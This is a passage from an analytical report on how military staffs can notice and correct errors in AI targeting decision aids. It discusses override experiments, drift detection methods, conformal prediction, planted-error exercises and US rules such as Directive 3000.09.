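People who have a control may not use it well. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to predict high-school students' results in a mathematics test. Participants could use a statistical model but learned that its estimates were off by 17.5 percentile points on average. In the first study, only 32% of those who had to take the model's forecasts unchanged chose to use it. The share was 76% among people who could move each forecast by up to 10 points, and 73% among people who could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts.

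The size of the permitted change hardly mattered. In a second study, with 816 people, 47% chose the model when it was fixed, and about 70% chose it when they could adjust it, whether the limit was 10, 5 or 2 points. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) lists a desire for agency among the causes of aversion. That desire may explain why such slight control was enough.

A slider that barely affects an aid's output may still make people comfortable relying on it. This is useful to a headquarters whose staff ignore a good aid, but worrying when the aid has gone wrong. In the third study, participants completed ten forecasts and then chose a method for ten more. Of those who had been able to adjust the model in the first round, 30% chose to use it without adjustment in the second, compared with 12% of those who had not. Part of the gap may have arisen because the second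 group had made no forecasts of their own, so they had not seen how inaccurate their own forecasts were likely to be.

In the first round of the third study, the experimenters assigned the methods at random. People who could change the forecasts freely were significantly less accurate than the model alone, while people with a 10-point limit were about as accurate as the model. The table gives the errors in the second round, when participants had chosen their own methods, so differences between the people may account for some of the gaps.

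| Method chosen for the second round | Average error, in percentile points |
|---|---|
| Model, adjusted by up to 10 points | 17.90 |
| Model alone | 18.20 |
| Model, adjusted freely | 20.25 |
| Own forecasts | 24.50 |

Dietvorst and colleagues cite five earlier studies to support the view that people often make statistical forecasts worse by changing them, and two as evidence that large changes can help when the forecaster has important information that the model lacks. This exception covers the cases that matter most to a staff. An officer who has just spoken to a unit beside the target should have wide freedom to overrule the aid. An officer who has looked at the same image as the aid and formed a different impression has a weaker case for overruling it, unless she is known to be better at reading such images. An override form could include a field for information the officer has and the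 aid lacks.

In the experiment on forecasting students' test scores, the model performed as described, and participants overrode individual forecasts without tuning the model. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how well people would tune an aid or whether they would notice that it had deteriorated.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the largest review of people working with AI, covers 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations. Explanations and confidence scores made no significant difference to these results, so a confidence figure beside each target may not help officers judge when to overrule the aid.

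Much depended on who was better at the task. Where people alone outperformed the AI, combining them beat both, by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used AI of equal accuracy for different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
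| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

People who are good at a task may also be good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, a headquarters should find out how its analysts compare with the aid on each kind of output before deciding how freely they may overrule it. The same analyst might be allowed to make the final decision on whether a vehicle is a truck but have very little say over a delivery schedule.

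These averages are a poor guide to emergencies, though, because they mostly describe an AI performing at its usual level, and the power to override is partly meant for when it performs worse. An aid that beats its reviewers in testing can become less accurate than they are after the enemy changes its decoys. If overrides had been limited because they lower average accuracy, the staff would then lack that protection when they needed it. The experiments also varied enormously, and much of the variation remains unexplained.

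Later results are also mixed. In Shaw and Nave's first puzzle study, people with the assistant solved about 51% of the puzzles, barely more than the assistant's own 50%. In more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Only three experiments divided the work in advance, giving some sub-tasks to people and others to the AI. Their average result was positive, at 0.22, but the confidence interval runs from −0.42 to 0.87. Playbooks depend on that kind of division, which is perhaps the most promising arrangement but has been among the least tested.

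### Different settings in different units

Local commanders have good reasons to want their own settings. Suppose a second brigade uses the same vision model in a quieter district, where only 20 of 2,000 candidates are real targets. If the model finds the same share of real targets and wrongly flags the same share of other candidates as in the first district, the loose threshold shows 16 real targets and 99 false ones, a precision of 14%, compared with 64% in the first district. Even the strict threshold shows 11 false targets for every 10 real ones. So even with nothing wrong with the model, a single setting would serve at least one brigade badly.

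When brigades use different settings, a higher headquarters can misread their reports. If two brigades face identical enemies, the one with the strict setting might report 110 candidates and the one with the loose setting 250. A division staff that sees only the totals may conclude that the second brigade faces more than twice as many targets and send it the artillery. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose drafting ammunition orders automatically from Maven's target data and fire plans, which could carry the same distortion into the supply system. They also report that American units are acquiring and trying out aids separately, which speeds up innovation but makes coordination and control harder.

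A partial solution is for each brigade to keep the scores of all 2,000 candidates, including those below its threshold. The division could then recount both brigades' candidates at one reference threshold while each brigade kept using its own. This would not work if the brigades had different model versions, whose scores may not be comparable, so the case for a common model is stronger than the case for a common threshold.

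Someone also has to decide whose setting applies when commanders disagree. In Miller's bandwidth prototype, each commander chose how to combine his priorities with a subordinate's. His value could act as a ceiling or a floor, or the software could average the two. In one example, a unit gives a request an importance of 0.9. Its immediate superior has set 0.5 and chosen to have his value replace the unit's. The next commander up has set 0.7 and chosen to average, so the final value is 0.6 and the unit's 0.9 has no effect on it. It may be right to overrule the unit, which doesn't know what others need, but the unit should at least be able to see that it was overruled.

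Ceilings and floors on an aid's settings could limit how far each rank can adjust them. A company commander might be free to make a strike threshold stricter but need the brigade's permission to loosen it beyond a set point. Anyone could add a protected site, but only a higher headquarters could remove one. These limits deliberately make safeguards harder to relax than to tighten, because wrongly protecting a site usually means a missed opportunity, while wrongly removing its protection can get people killed. Troops under attack would need an exception because they may have no time to ask for permission.

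Matei and Reed want front-line units to receive only the information they need for their task, while headquarters sees much more. This protects a busy captain from overload, but it may leave him unable to tell whether a threshold is wrong or the enemy has moved. Matei and Reed also warn that headquarters' fuller picture can tempt senior leaders to micromanage. A general who can adjust every company's settings from his desk may do so without knowing what the captain can see on the ground.

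Whoever changes a setting should leave a record of it. A useful log would give the old and new values, the time, the person, the reason and the outputs produced under each setting. After a mistaken strike, investigators could use it to establish how the aid was set, which Fogarty's analysts could not fully do for the consoles on Vincennes. During operations, it would show a relieving officer that the previous shift had loosened a threshold. But the log could discourage overrides if superiors treat them as a sign of distrust. Matei and Reed suggest tracking how often commanders adopt an aid's recommendations, as a measure of trust. An officer who knows that her superiors want that figure to rise has a reason to approve a doubtful target.

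Expiry times can reset settings that people forget to change back. A threshold loosened during a rocket attack could return to its previous value after 12 hours unless somebody renews it, and encoded intent could lapse with the order it came from. Protection for sites such as hospitals should not expire this way, because the passage of time does not change what the site is. The software could instead prompt a review and keep the protection until someone with authority removes it. Renewal can also become a habit, so someone outside the unit should probably review a setting that the unit has renewed ten times.

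Public descriptions of the fielded aids don't establish whether any of them has limits by rank or expiry times. Both would matter most to units that lose their connection, a problem Kumashiro raised when he suggested encoding intent. A headquarters can't send new weights to a battalion whose link is down, so the battalion's aid will keep applying the old ones. An expiry time would still work because it needs only a clock. When it runs out, the aid can stop ranking targets by the old priorities and alert the battalion's staff that it has no current ones. The staff can then fall back on what they know of the commander's intent.

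## Methods that help staffs notice deviation

These controls are useful only once someone notices a problem, and engineers and psychologists have developed many methods to help people notice. Some methods put a warning on a single recommendation, some look for a trend across many, some check the underlying data, and some change how the reviewer works. They reveal different kinds of deviation, and most take up reviewers' time.

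### Confidence scores

The easiest warning to provide is a confidence score beside each output. Scores are calibrated if, for example, about 80 of every 100 outputs marked 80% are right. Neural networks often give scores that are too high, and engineers correct them using test cases with known answers. A staff could then recheck every output scored below, say, 70%.

A model's confidence scores can help staffs notice misread images, provided the scores are lower when the model errs. They do not reveal an outdated record, because a model can rightly give 99% to "large building beside a naval base" without any information about who is inside. A high score also does not show that the commander still wants the target.

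Calibration can also fail without any visible sign. Suppose 90% of the outputs marked 90% were right last month, but the enemy has since changed camouflage. The display will still show 90%, even if fewer of those outputs are now right. Vaccaro and colleagues' review suggested that even accurate scores may not help people much.

### A set of possible answers

Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set of plausible ones. An engineer takes cases with known answers that the model did not see in training, and calculates a score s(x,y) for each, where x is the image and y is its true label. In *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (2025), the score is 1 minus the probability that the model gives to that label, so a low score means a good fit. The engineer chooses a cut-off q that includes nearly all of these scores. For a new image, the aid displays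 every label that scores at or below the cut-off:

C(x) = {y : s(x,y) ≤ q}

For a tolerated error rate of α and n calibration cases, the engineer sorts the calibration scores from smallest to largest and sets q to the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up to a whole number. The set then contains the true label with probability at least 1 − α.

With 99 calibration images and an α of 10%, the cut-off is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.85, the set includes every label that the model gives at least 15%. An image that gets 55% for "launcher", 30% for "lorry" and 10% for "crane" would appear as "launcher or lorry", so the analyst knows what to look for.

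The guarantee covers images on average, so an aid can meet it and still do badly on one type of image. If 900 of 1,000 images show lorries and 100 show launchers, an aid could meet a 90% target by including the correct answer for 840 lorries and only 60 launchers. A commander would rather have a guarantee for the errors that kill people, but that takes many cases where those errors could occur. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) tested whether limits on severe errors could be certified in three medical imaging datasets. A 5% limit could be certified in two of them, but none had enough severe cases to certify a 1% limit, even if the model had made no errors on them. For a single claim, it takes 299 cases without an error to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. Few armed forces will have that many verified images of, for example, schools in former barracks.

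The guarantee also assumes that new data resemble the calibration data, and drift breaks that assumption. In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024), Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues calibrated prediction sets to contain the right label 95% of the time. When they distorted the photographs with heavy blur, snow or frost, that rate fell to about 80%.

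They also tested whether the sets helped people. Each of the 600 participants labelled 16 photographs, 12 of them distorted, choosing from a list of 1,000 labels. This took about 75 seconds per photograph, close to the 86 seconds of the lone reviewer in the first section. Some participants had no advice, and others saw the model's best guess, its ten best guesses or a conformal set. The table gives their accuracy on the hardest distorted photographs, where the model's best guess was almost always wrong.

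| Hard, distorted photographs | No advice | Best guess | Ten best guesses | Conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets averaging 30 labels | 23.6% | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Sets averaging 91 labels | 52.2% | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

In both rows, people did worse with the best guess than with no advice. The conformal sets prevented this harm, and in the first row they nearly doubled unaided accuracy. But on easy distorted photographs people did worst with the sets, with 79.5% accuracy compared with 89.6% with the best guess, presumably because they had to search through wrong labels. A targeting aid with five or six labels would produce shorter sets, and a set containing nearly all the labels would be a clear signal to ignore the aid and look for other evidence.

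Other results are more favourable. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) found in a preregistered trial that people were more accurate with conformal sets than with fixed-size sets with the same coverage. In *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026), a study of cancer classification, the set contained the right label in 79.7% of cases where the model's best guess was wrong, though doctors might not have picked that label from the set. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) warns against drawing general conclusions from any single experiment.

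*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021) describes a conformal method that reaches its target coverage over long periods, however the data change. The method widens its prediction sets after misses, so it needs the right answer soon after each prediction, and a targeting staff rarely gets answers that soon.

### Counting errors

A staff can detect drift efficiently with a sequential test, updating a tally after each verified output and ending the test as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

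Suppose an aid was 95% accurate in testing and the staff wants to know whether its accuracy has fallen to 85%. The staff keeps a tally that starts at 1 and updates it after each verified output. An error is three times as likely at 85% accuracy as at 95% (15% against 5%), so each error multiplies the tally by 3. A correct output is slightly less likely (85% against 95%), so each one multiplies the tally by about 0.89. If the staff accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 5% risk of a false all-clear, it raises the alarm when the tally reaches 19 and gives the all-clear when the tally falls to 1/19.

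Three errors at the start take the tally to 27 and trigger the alarm at once. Otherwise, about ten correct outputs cancel out one error. To find how long the test takes on average, work in natural logarithms, where the two limits are 2.94 and −2.94. If accuracy has fallen to 85%, then 95% of tests end at the upper limit and 5% at the lower one, so the average end point is 2.65. Each verified output moves the logarithm up by 0.070 on average:

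2.65 ÷ 0.070 ≈ 38 verified outputs

If accuracy is still 95%, the test needs about 52 verified outputs to give the all-clear, and the staff then has to start it again. One in twenty of these repeated tests will give a false alarm, or about one for every 1,000 verified outputs. Staffs that want to monitor an aid indefinitely can use an "anytime-valid" test, which, as *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) explains, limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long the test runs. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) gives one for a model in use. It calculates the highest plausible error rate in testing and the lowest plausible one since, and raises the alarm when the second exceeds the first by more than the user has agreed to tolerate. Limiting false alarms in this way usually makes the test slower to detect a real fall in accuracy.

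Only verified outputs count toward the 38. If the staff ever learns the truth about only one output in ten, about 380 will pass before the alarm, and about 57 of them will be wrong. At 340 a day, the average pace of American strikes in the Iran campaign, 380 outputs take little more than a day. But if each verification takes a week to arrive, another 2,400 or so will pass in the meantime, about 360 of them wrong.

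Most verification in war comes from battle damage assessment, which establishes what a strike hit and with what effect. It is slow and covers an unrepresentative part of the aid's output. Nobody assesses targets that the staff rejected. Drones may also get a poorer view of strikes in towns than in open country, so if the aid has deteriorated only in towns, the tally may never reach 19. A better approach is to draw recommendations at random before any strike and have analysts check them against a source the aid doesn't use. At ten minutes each, 38 checks take a little over six hours.

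### Alarms that don't need the truth

Because verified outcomes are scarce, engineers also monitor the inputs. Software can measure how much a new image differs from the training data, then either flag that image or track the average score over time. *Combine and Conquer* (2024) tested this on a stream of gradually corrupted photographs. The average score over the latest 64 images had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's accuracy, although the software had no access to the right answers. The method may therefore help detect when sandstorms, damaged cameras or unfamiliar terrain make a model less accurate.

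Monitoring input images is much less promising when what they show takes on a new meaning but looks the same. If the enemy starts carrying rockets in bread vans, the vans look the same as before. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulated a comparable problem in a mental-health classifier. The model got worse, but tests on the three inputs that mattered most to its predictions detected no change. Alarms across all 22 inputs sometimes sounded even before the model had deteriorated. Chance alone can cause this, because if each of 22 independent alarms has a 1% chance of sounding wrongly, at least one will sound about 20% of the time. An alarm based on real outcomes sounded soon after the decline when outcomes arrived instantly, but it never sounded during the simulation when they arrived after realistic delays of months or years.

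Some methods estimate the missing outcomes. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) uses software to predict which outputs are likely to be wrong, then tests whether their share has risen. It can limit false alarms only if those predictions remain good enough in the new conditions, which drift makes uncertain. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) monitors disagreement instead, but its reported detection rates varied noticeably between runs.

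False alarms matter more when staffs have little time to check them. Suppose software matches the unhurried reviewer in the first section, raising 130 alarms, 35 of them correct. Checking them all at ten minutes each takes nearly 22 hours. If the staff has time for only 40 and picks them at random, it will find about 11 errors. An officer who has dismissed about three alarms for every real one may stop opening them. It would be better to rank the alarms by the harm a mistake would do and show only as many as the shift can check.

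### Checking the data

These methods would probably not have revealed that the building in Minab had become a school, because the error was in a database. The obvious remedy for stale data is to label each record with its age and origin. Such a label takes a reviewer only a second to read, but commanders before the Minab strike reportedly received age warnings and approved targets anyway. A label will probably do more if it prompts a specific check. An officer who reads "Last image 2013, 80 metres from houses, no review since" knows what to ask an analyst for, whereas "data may be out of date" applies to too many targets to single one out for checking.

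Software can shorten the list of sites that analysts need to check by comparing a picture from the date of the record with a recent one and flagging differences, such as a new fence. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 sites have changed use, and that the software flags 8 of them along with 20% of the other 990, because of shadows, seasons and ordinary building work. Analysts would then check 206 sites instead of 1,000, which at 10 minutes each would take about 34 hours instead of 167. Ten analysts could finish in about three and a half hours. The software would miss the other two changed sites, possibly because they looked the same from above, as a barracks might after it starts housing refugees.

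Cross-checks against other databases can catch some of those errors if the databases are independent. Two records copied from a third will always agree, so a staff should count the original sources of the information rather than the systems that contain it. A business directory or a map made by volunteers may be less reliable on average than a military database but more useful as a check, because it contains different mistakes. However, the enemy can edit a public map to label a rocket depot as a clinic, so a staff should investigate a mismatch before deciding which record is right.

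These checks have had much less public testing than confidence displays, so estimates of their hit rates are largely guesswork. One practical advantage is that staffs can run most of them before a war, when analysts have far more time to spare.

### Making the reviewer think first

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) divides remedies for over-reliance into those that help people understand how reliable the system is and those that get them to weigh the evidence themselves. The latter include "cognitive forcing", which interrupts a quick decision so that the person has to think.

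*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared both approaches. Its 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave advice that was wrong a quarter of the time. Some participants saw the advice immediately with an explanation, and one version also showed a confidence figure when confidence was low. Others had to decide before seeing the advice, press a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

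| Identifying the ingredient to replace | No AI | Explanation | Forced reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

When the advice was wrong, forced reflection more than tripled the share of correct answers, an effect of 0.66 standard deviations. People who were forced to reflect still did far worse than those who saw no advice. The three ways of forcing reflection did not differ significantly from one another, nor did explanations with the confidence figure differ significantly from those without it.

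Overall accuracy hardly changed, so forced reflection must have made people less accurate when the AI was right. By subtraction, accuracy on those questions fell from roughly 72% to 67%. If each departure from the advice counts as a rejection, d′ rose from about 0.2 to 0.5, meaning people became a little better at telling good advice from bad. They also became a little more suspicious of all advice. For a targeting staff, that trade-off is probably worthwhile, because a wrong strike usually does more harm than a delayed one.

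Making reviewers wait for the AI's advice, or decide before seeing it, takes a lot of time. A 30-second wait on each of 1,000 recommendations adds up to more than eight hours. Deciding first takes even longer if the reviewer does it properly, and a reviewer in a hurry can enter any answer to get to the advice. People also tended to do worse on cases the AI got wrong when they used the designs they liked and trusted more, so a staff's preferences are a poor guide to which design to buy. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption increases mental load and can lower performance. A headquarters could reserve these methods for targets near civilians and a random tenth of other targets.

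Officers who make their own judgment before seeing the aid's output can catch images it has misread. They can also catch outdated priorities if they write down what the commander now wants before opening the ranked list. Deciding first won't reveal a stale record if their first judgment relies on that same record.

### Explanations that are easy to check

Most of the evidence suggests that explanations do little to help people notice an aid's mistakes. *Is That Clear?* (2026) and *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) both cite experiments in which explanations made people more willing to accept advice, including wrong advice. Buçinca and her colleagues suggest that people treat an explanation as a general sign that the aid is competent instead of reading it critically. In the experiments described earlier, explanations did not clearly benefit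 the clinicians in the JAMA trial, and *Black Box Warfare* did not show that they helped Israeli personnel catch errors.

Whether an explanation helps seems to depend on the effort of checking it. Explanations can reduce over-reliance when people find checking them easier than doing the task themselves, or when they have something to gain from checking. Following a link that exposes invented text takes a minute, but judging a heat map over an image takes about as much skill as judging the image itself. *Is That Clear?* also cites evidence that questions designed to make people reason help them spot flawed claims. An aid could display the question "Which report places the launcher here after Monday?" and leave the analyst to find the report.

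General warnings are easier to provide but probably much less effective. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists a randomised trial, *"ChatGPT can make mistakes" warnings fail*. It also describes a study of 77 people who used a language model that researchers had filled with plausible misinformation. Those who relied on the model most pasted in whole paragraphs and skipped their own first reading of the task. Some people accepted false information even after hesitating over it.

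People may also check carefully and still miss errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants supervised an AI agent that wrote software, sometimes with defects that produced no visible failure. Participants who missed these defects were often highly confident. Some ran generic checks that could not have revealed the problem, and others saw evidence of it but misread it. "Verify the target" is a similarly generic instruction, while "Compare the building with an image from this month" specifies a check that could reveal an error.

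### A second model as critic

A second AI model can review every output without getting tired, and a staff then needs to check only the outputs where the two models disagree. The second model is more useful the more its mistakes differ from the first model's. The traffic light in the ChatGPT-5.1 trial had this advantage, because there was no particular reason to expect its three models to share the planted errors. But as Gan and Gan (2026) point out in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, a reviewer and a second model may both rely on the same wrong reference.

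Gan and Gan offer a way to measure what a critic adds. If the person and the critic have independent evidence, the squares of their d′ values add up. A reviewer who catches 50% of errors at a 5% false-alarm rate has a d′ of about 1.6. With a critic whose own d′ is 2.5, the pair should reach

√(1.6² + 2.5²) ≈ 3.0

and catch about 91% at the same false-alarm rate. If a test shows them catching only 75%, the two sources overlap or the reviewer is deferring to the critic. The formula works for a critic that gives graded scores, since a simple pass or fail throws away some of its evidence.

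A good automated checker can also weaken the people it supports. In Gan and Gan's simulation, an organisation with the best checker catches 99.3% of errors while the checker works, but only 21.5% when it first fails, because the staff has stopped practising. With the weakest checker, the figures are 86.8% and 75.0%. These results are simulated, and the closest real-world evidence Gan and Gan cite comes from colonoscopy. After AI was introduced, doctors working without it found precancerous growths in 22.4% of examinations, down from 28.4%, though other changes could explain some of the fall. The simulation also suggests that, in an emergency, the unpractised staff can catch more errors by rejecting more freely. If it lets the false-alarm rate rise from 5% to 20% when the checker fails, it catches 50.6% of errors instead of 21.5%.

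### Planted errors at airports

Airports have tested security officers for years by planting known cases. X-ray machines add images of bombs, guns and knives to the X-ray images of a small share of real bags and record whether the officer notices. The officer learns the result at once and then inspects the bag again without the fake. This measures performance and counters the tendency to miss things that almost never appear.

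In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed 1.2 million planted images seen by 728 officers at a European airport over four years. When the images were hard enough that officers missed more than 10% of them, about 100 per officer gave a score reliable enough for a first indication. A score reliable enough to justify sending an individual officer for retraining required between 159 and 324 images in half a year.

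The scores also predicted performance against real objects. The airport ran 1,184 covert tests in which people tried to smuggle prohibited items through, and officers caught 79% of them. Officers who scored one standard deviation higher on planted images had nearly 50% higher odds of catching the smuggler. But hit rates were higher on planted images than in the covert tests, so the scores overstated how often officers caught real objects. Unrealistic images may be one reason. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) found that about a third of planted images contained artefacts or implausible scenes. Officers may also have recognised images they had seen before.

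The airport's data also lack a usable false-alarm rate, so an officer who stopped every bag would get a perfect score. A military version has to include sound recommendations and count how many of them reviewers reject.

Planting errors in exercises avoids the danger of planting them in live targeting, where a fake target that gets past a tired reviewer could lead to a strike on whatever is at those coordinates. Missing a planted fake threat in airport screening has no such consequence. A targeting system could remove planted items automatically before approval, but nobody should have to rely on that working every time.

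### A measure for exercises

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) treats missed planted errors as direct evidence that a reviewer's judgment has degraded. That goes a little far, since the information provided may have made an error impossible to see. The organisers of such a test should first confirm that a fresh analyst with enough time can find each planted error. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) proposes a procedure for scientific work that would transfer well. The organisers establish the right answer independently, keep a verified version, introduce one known error, and compare people who know they are auditing with people who don't. If a staff catches 80% of errors when told to look for them and 40% when not, it has the skill to find them but lacks the habit or the time.

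Gan and Gan calculate that an exercise with 100 wrong and 100 sound recommendations would estimate d′ with a standard error of about 0.25, if the staff catches half the errors and has a 5% false-alarm rate. But reviewers would soon notice that half the recommendations were wrong. At a more natural error rate of 5%, the exercise needs 2,000 recommendations to include 100 wrong ones, and the standard error falls to about 0.13. At 86 seconds each, reviewing them takes 48 hours, or just under five hours for each of ten people.

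Time to correction should run from the moment the error appears until every list and database in the exercise has the right version. An average time would leave out the errors that nobody corrected, so it is better to report the share corrected by set deadlines.

| Planted error (hypothetical exercise) | Planted | Noticed | Corrected within 1 hour | Corrected within 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
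| Misread image | 25 | 20 | 18 | 19 |
| Invented source | 25 | 12 | 8 | 11 |
| Stale record | 25 | 8 | 1 | 3 |
| Outdated priority | 25 | 10 | 4 | 9 |
| Sound recommendations wrongly rejected | 95 of 1,900 | | | |

The overall hit rate of 50% and false-alarm rate of 5% give a d′ of 1.6, but the hit rates for misread images and stale records differ greatly. With samples of only 25, the true hit rate for stale records could be anywhere from about 17% to 52%. That range is narrow enough to distinguish it from the rate for misread images, but not from the rate for outdated priorities. This staff needs recent images to notice more stale records. It also needs someone with authority to change the database, because a day after noticing eight of the wrong records, it had corrected only three.

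## Rules, training and oversight bodies

Staffs depend on their headquarters for the time, evidence and authority to catch and correct errors, and rules could require headquarters to provide these. But the main American rule on autonomy in the use of force, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, is about weapons and probably doesn't cover most decision aids.

### A directive about weapons

The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012. It defined an autonomous weapon system as one that can select and engage targets on its own once activated, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The current version, from January 2023, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The interface must be understandable to trained operators and show them the system's status. AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy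 in weapon systems")* also lists requirements for testing and for people to be able to intervene if a weapon behaves in unintended ways. Michael Horowitz, who led the revision and later co-wrote the West Point study, told reporters that the directive doesn't prohibit any particular weapon (Breaking Defense, 2023).

Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, argue that the directive does not cover software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action. They think such software has escaped scrutiny because people assume that a human decision at the end preserves human judgment. Annett and Giordano read the directive more broadly, as requiring human involvement whenever armed forces use AI-based systems in an engagement. The narrower reading better fits Horowitz's description of requirements for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems.

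It is unclear which decision aids the directive covers, because its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapons that use autonomy to identify targets, point them out to an operator or rank them. A vision model inside a launcher's fire-control system would probably count, but the same model on a headquarters server probably would not, even if staff used it to choose the launcher's targets.

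If a headquarters let its targeting software fire without human approval, the software would have to meet the requirements for an autonomous weapon, including a review by senior officials. Most of those requirements may no longer apply once an officer has to approve each target, even if each approval takes only 20 seconds.

Extending the directive to decision aids would help, but an aid could display its status accurately and still draw on a record ten years out of date.

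### Changes in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum requiring the Pentagon to rewrite the directive, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the rewrite was due by early September. No new version appeared to be public in early October. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argues for updating the directive's disputed definitions without replacing them.

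The memorandum also makes commanders at every level personally accountable. Small Wars Journal (2026) summarises this as accountability for censorship, ideological bias and unauthorised surveillance by AI, and does not mention wrong targets.

Congress may bring decision aids under the directive. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) describes the House and Senate versions of the annual defence bill as of July. The House version would require the Pentagon to update the directive to cover AI that supports, recommends or materially influences decisions about using force. The Senate version covers AI used in targeting as well as autonomous weapons. It would require training in how to question or override a system's output or disengage the system, and a repository of incidents in which systems failed. The two chambers still had to negotiate a common text, which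 they usually pass in December or January.

The Pentagon's AI strategy, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued on 9 January 2026, treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that doesn't reliably do what its users intend. A policy adopted the same day requires suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. According to Arms Control Today, the order implies that the department would reconsider its earlier restraints.

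The armed forces also revised their joint targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, the new text envisages a move from people initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In the first section's terms, people would move from in the loop to on the loop. The doctrine acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and the need for ethical guidelines, but doesn't provide any. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

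The doctrine warns against depending too much on AI output without human control, according to Mail.ru's *Bloomberg*, a Russian summary of the same report. The cockpit experiments suggest that such a general warning will do little by itself.

### What other countries have promised

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, covers military AI in general, including decision aids. States that endorse it say they should train the people who use these systems, or approve their use, to understand the systems' limits and reduce the risk of automation bias. But the declaration isn't legally binding, and it sets no standard for judging whether the training has worked, so the course taken by the doctors in Pakistan would presumably satisfy it, even though they missed many planted errors afterwards.

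A United Nations group of governmental experts has been discussing lethal autonomous weapon systems for years. Proposals before the group have included measures to reduce automation bias among operators, but these proposals are not binding. The group's mandate probably does not cover aids that leave the choice of target to a person. Human Rights Watch (2026) used wider UN discussions of military AI in June 2026 to call for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until states have agreed on rules.

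The law of armed conflict binds staffs that use decision aids and requires attackers to take feasible precautions to verify their targets. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) argue in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* that existing international law can already support a requirement for meaningful human control over these aids. They would still prefer a treaty or, failing that, specific rules in national doctrine and military manuals. Such rules could define in advance what "verify" means for a staff with a thousand targets to check.

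### Vetting, validation and who can say no

American targeting doctrine has two checks on a target. Vetting examines whether the intelligence about it is accurate, and validation examines whether striking it would be lawful and would serve the commander's objectives. The latest public edition dates from 2018, so some details may have changed.

A staff needs both vetting and validation because they catch different problems. Vetting can reveal a stale record, a misread image or an invented source, while validation can reveal that a target no longer serves the commander's intent. Yet vetting is the one a commander can skip, as the reporting on Minab made clear, and validation then starts from unchecked facts.

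An analyst can object to a target and a lawyer can advise against it, but the commander or an officer with delegated authority makes the decision. Service members must refuse a clearly unlawful order. That duty is little help when a record is out of date, because the order looks lawful to everyone who relies on the record.

British practice adds a policy adviser alongside the lawyer. According to an essay in War on the Rocks, the lawyer considers whether a strike could comply with international law, while the policy adviser considers whether it should happen at all. The policy adviser might object to a lawful strike that would wreck ceasefire talks. But unless she has a source outside the target folder, she is no better placed than the lawyer to discover that a targeted building is a school.

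### Training and incident reports

In one of the more practical sets of proposals, CSET suggests that commanders authorise an aid for a particular time, place and context, and prepare their staffs to change its settings as conditions change. Early tests of Maven show why this might matter. It identified tanks correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell to 30% in snow, according to Just Security. A commander who knew these figures could have forbidden staff to use it to find tanks in winter before it made a mistake.

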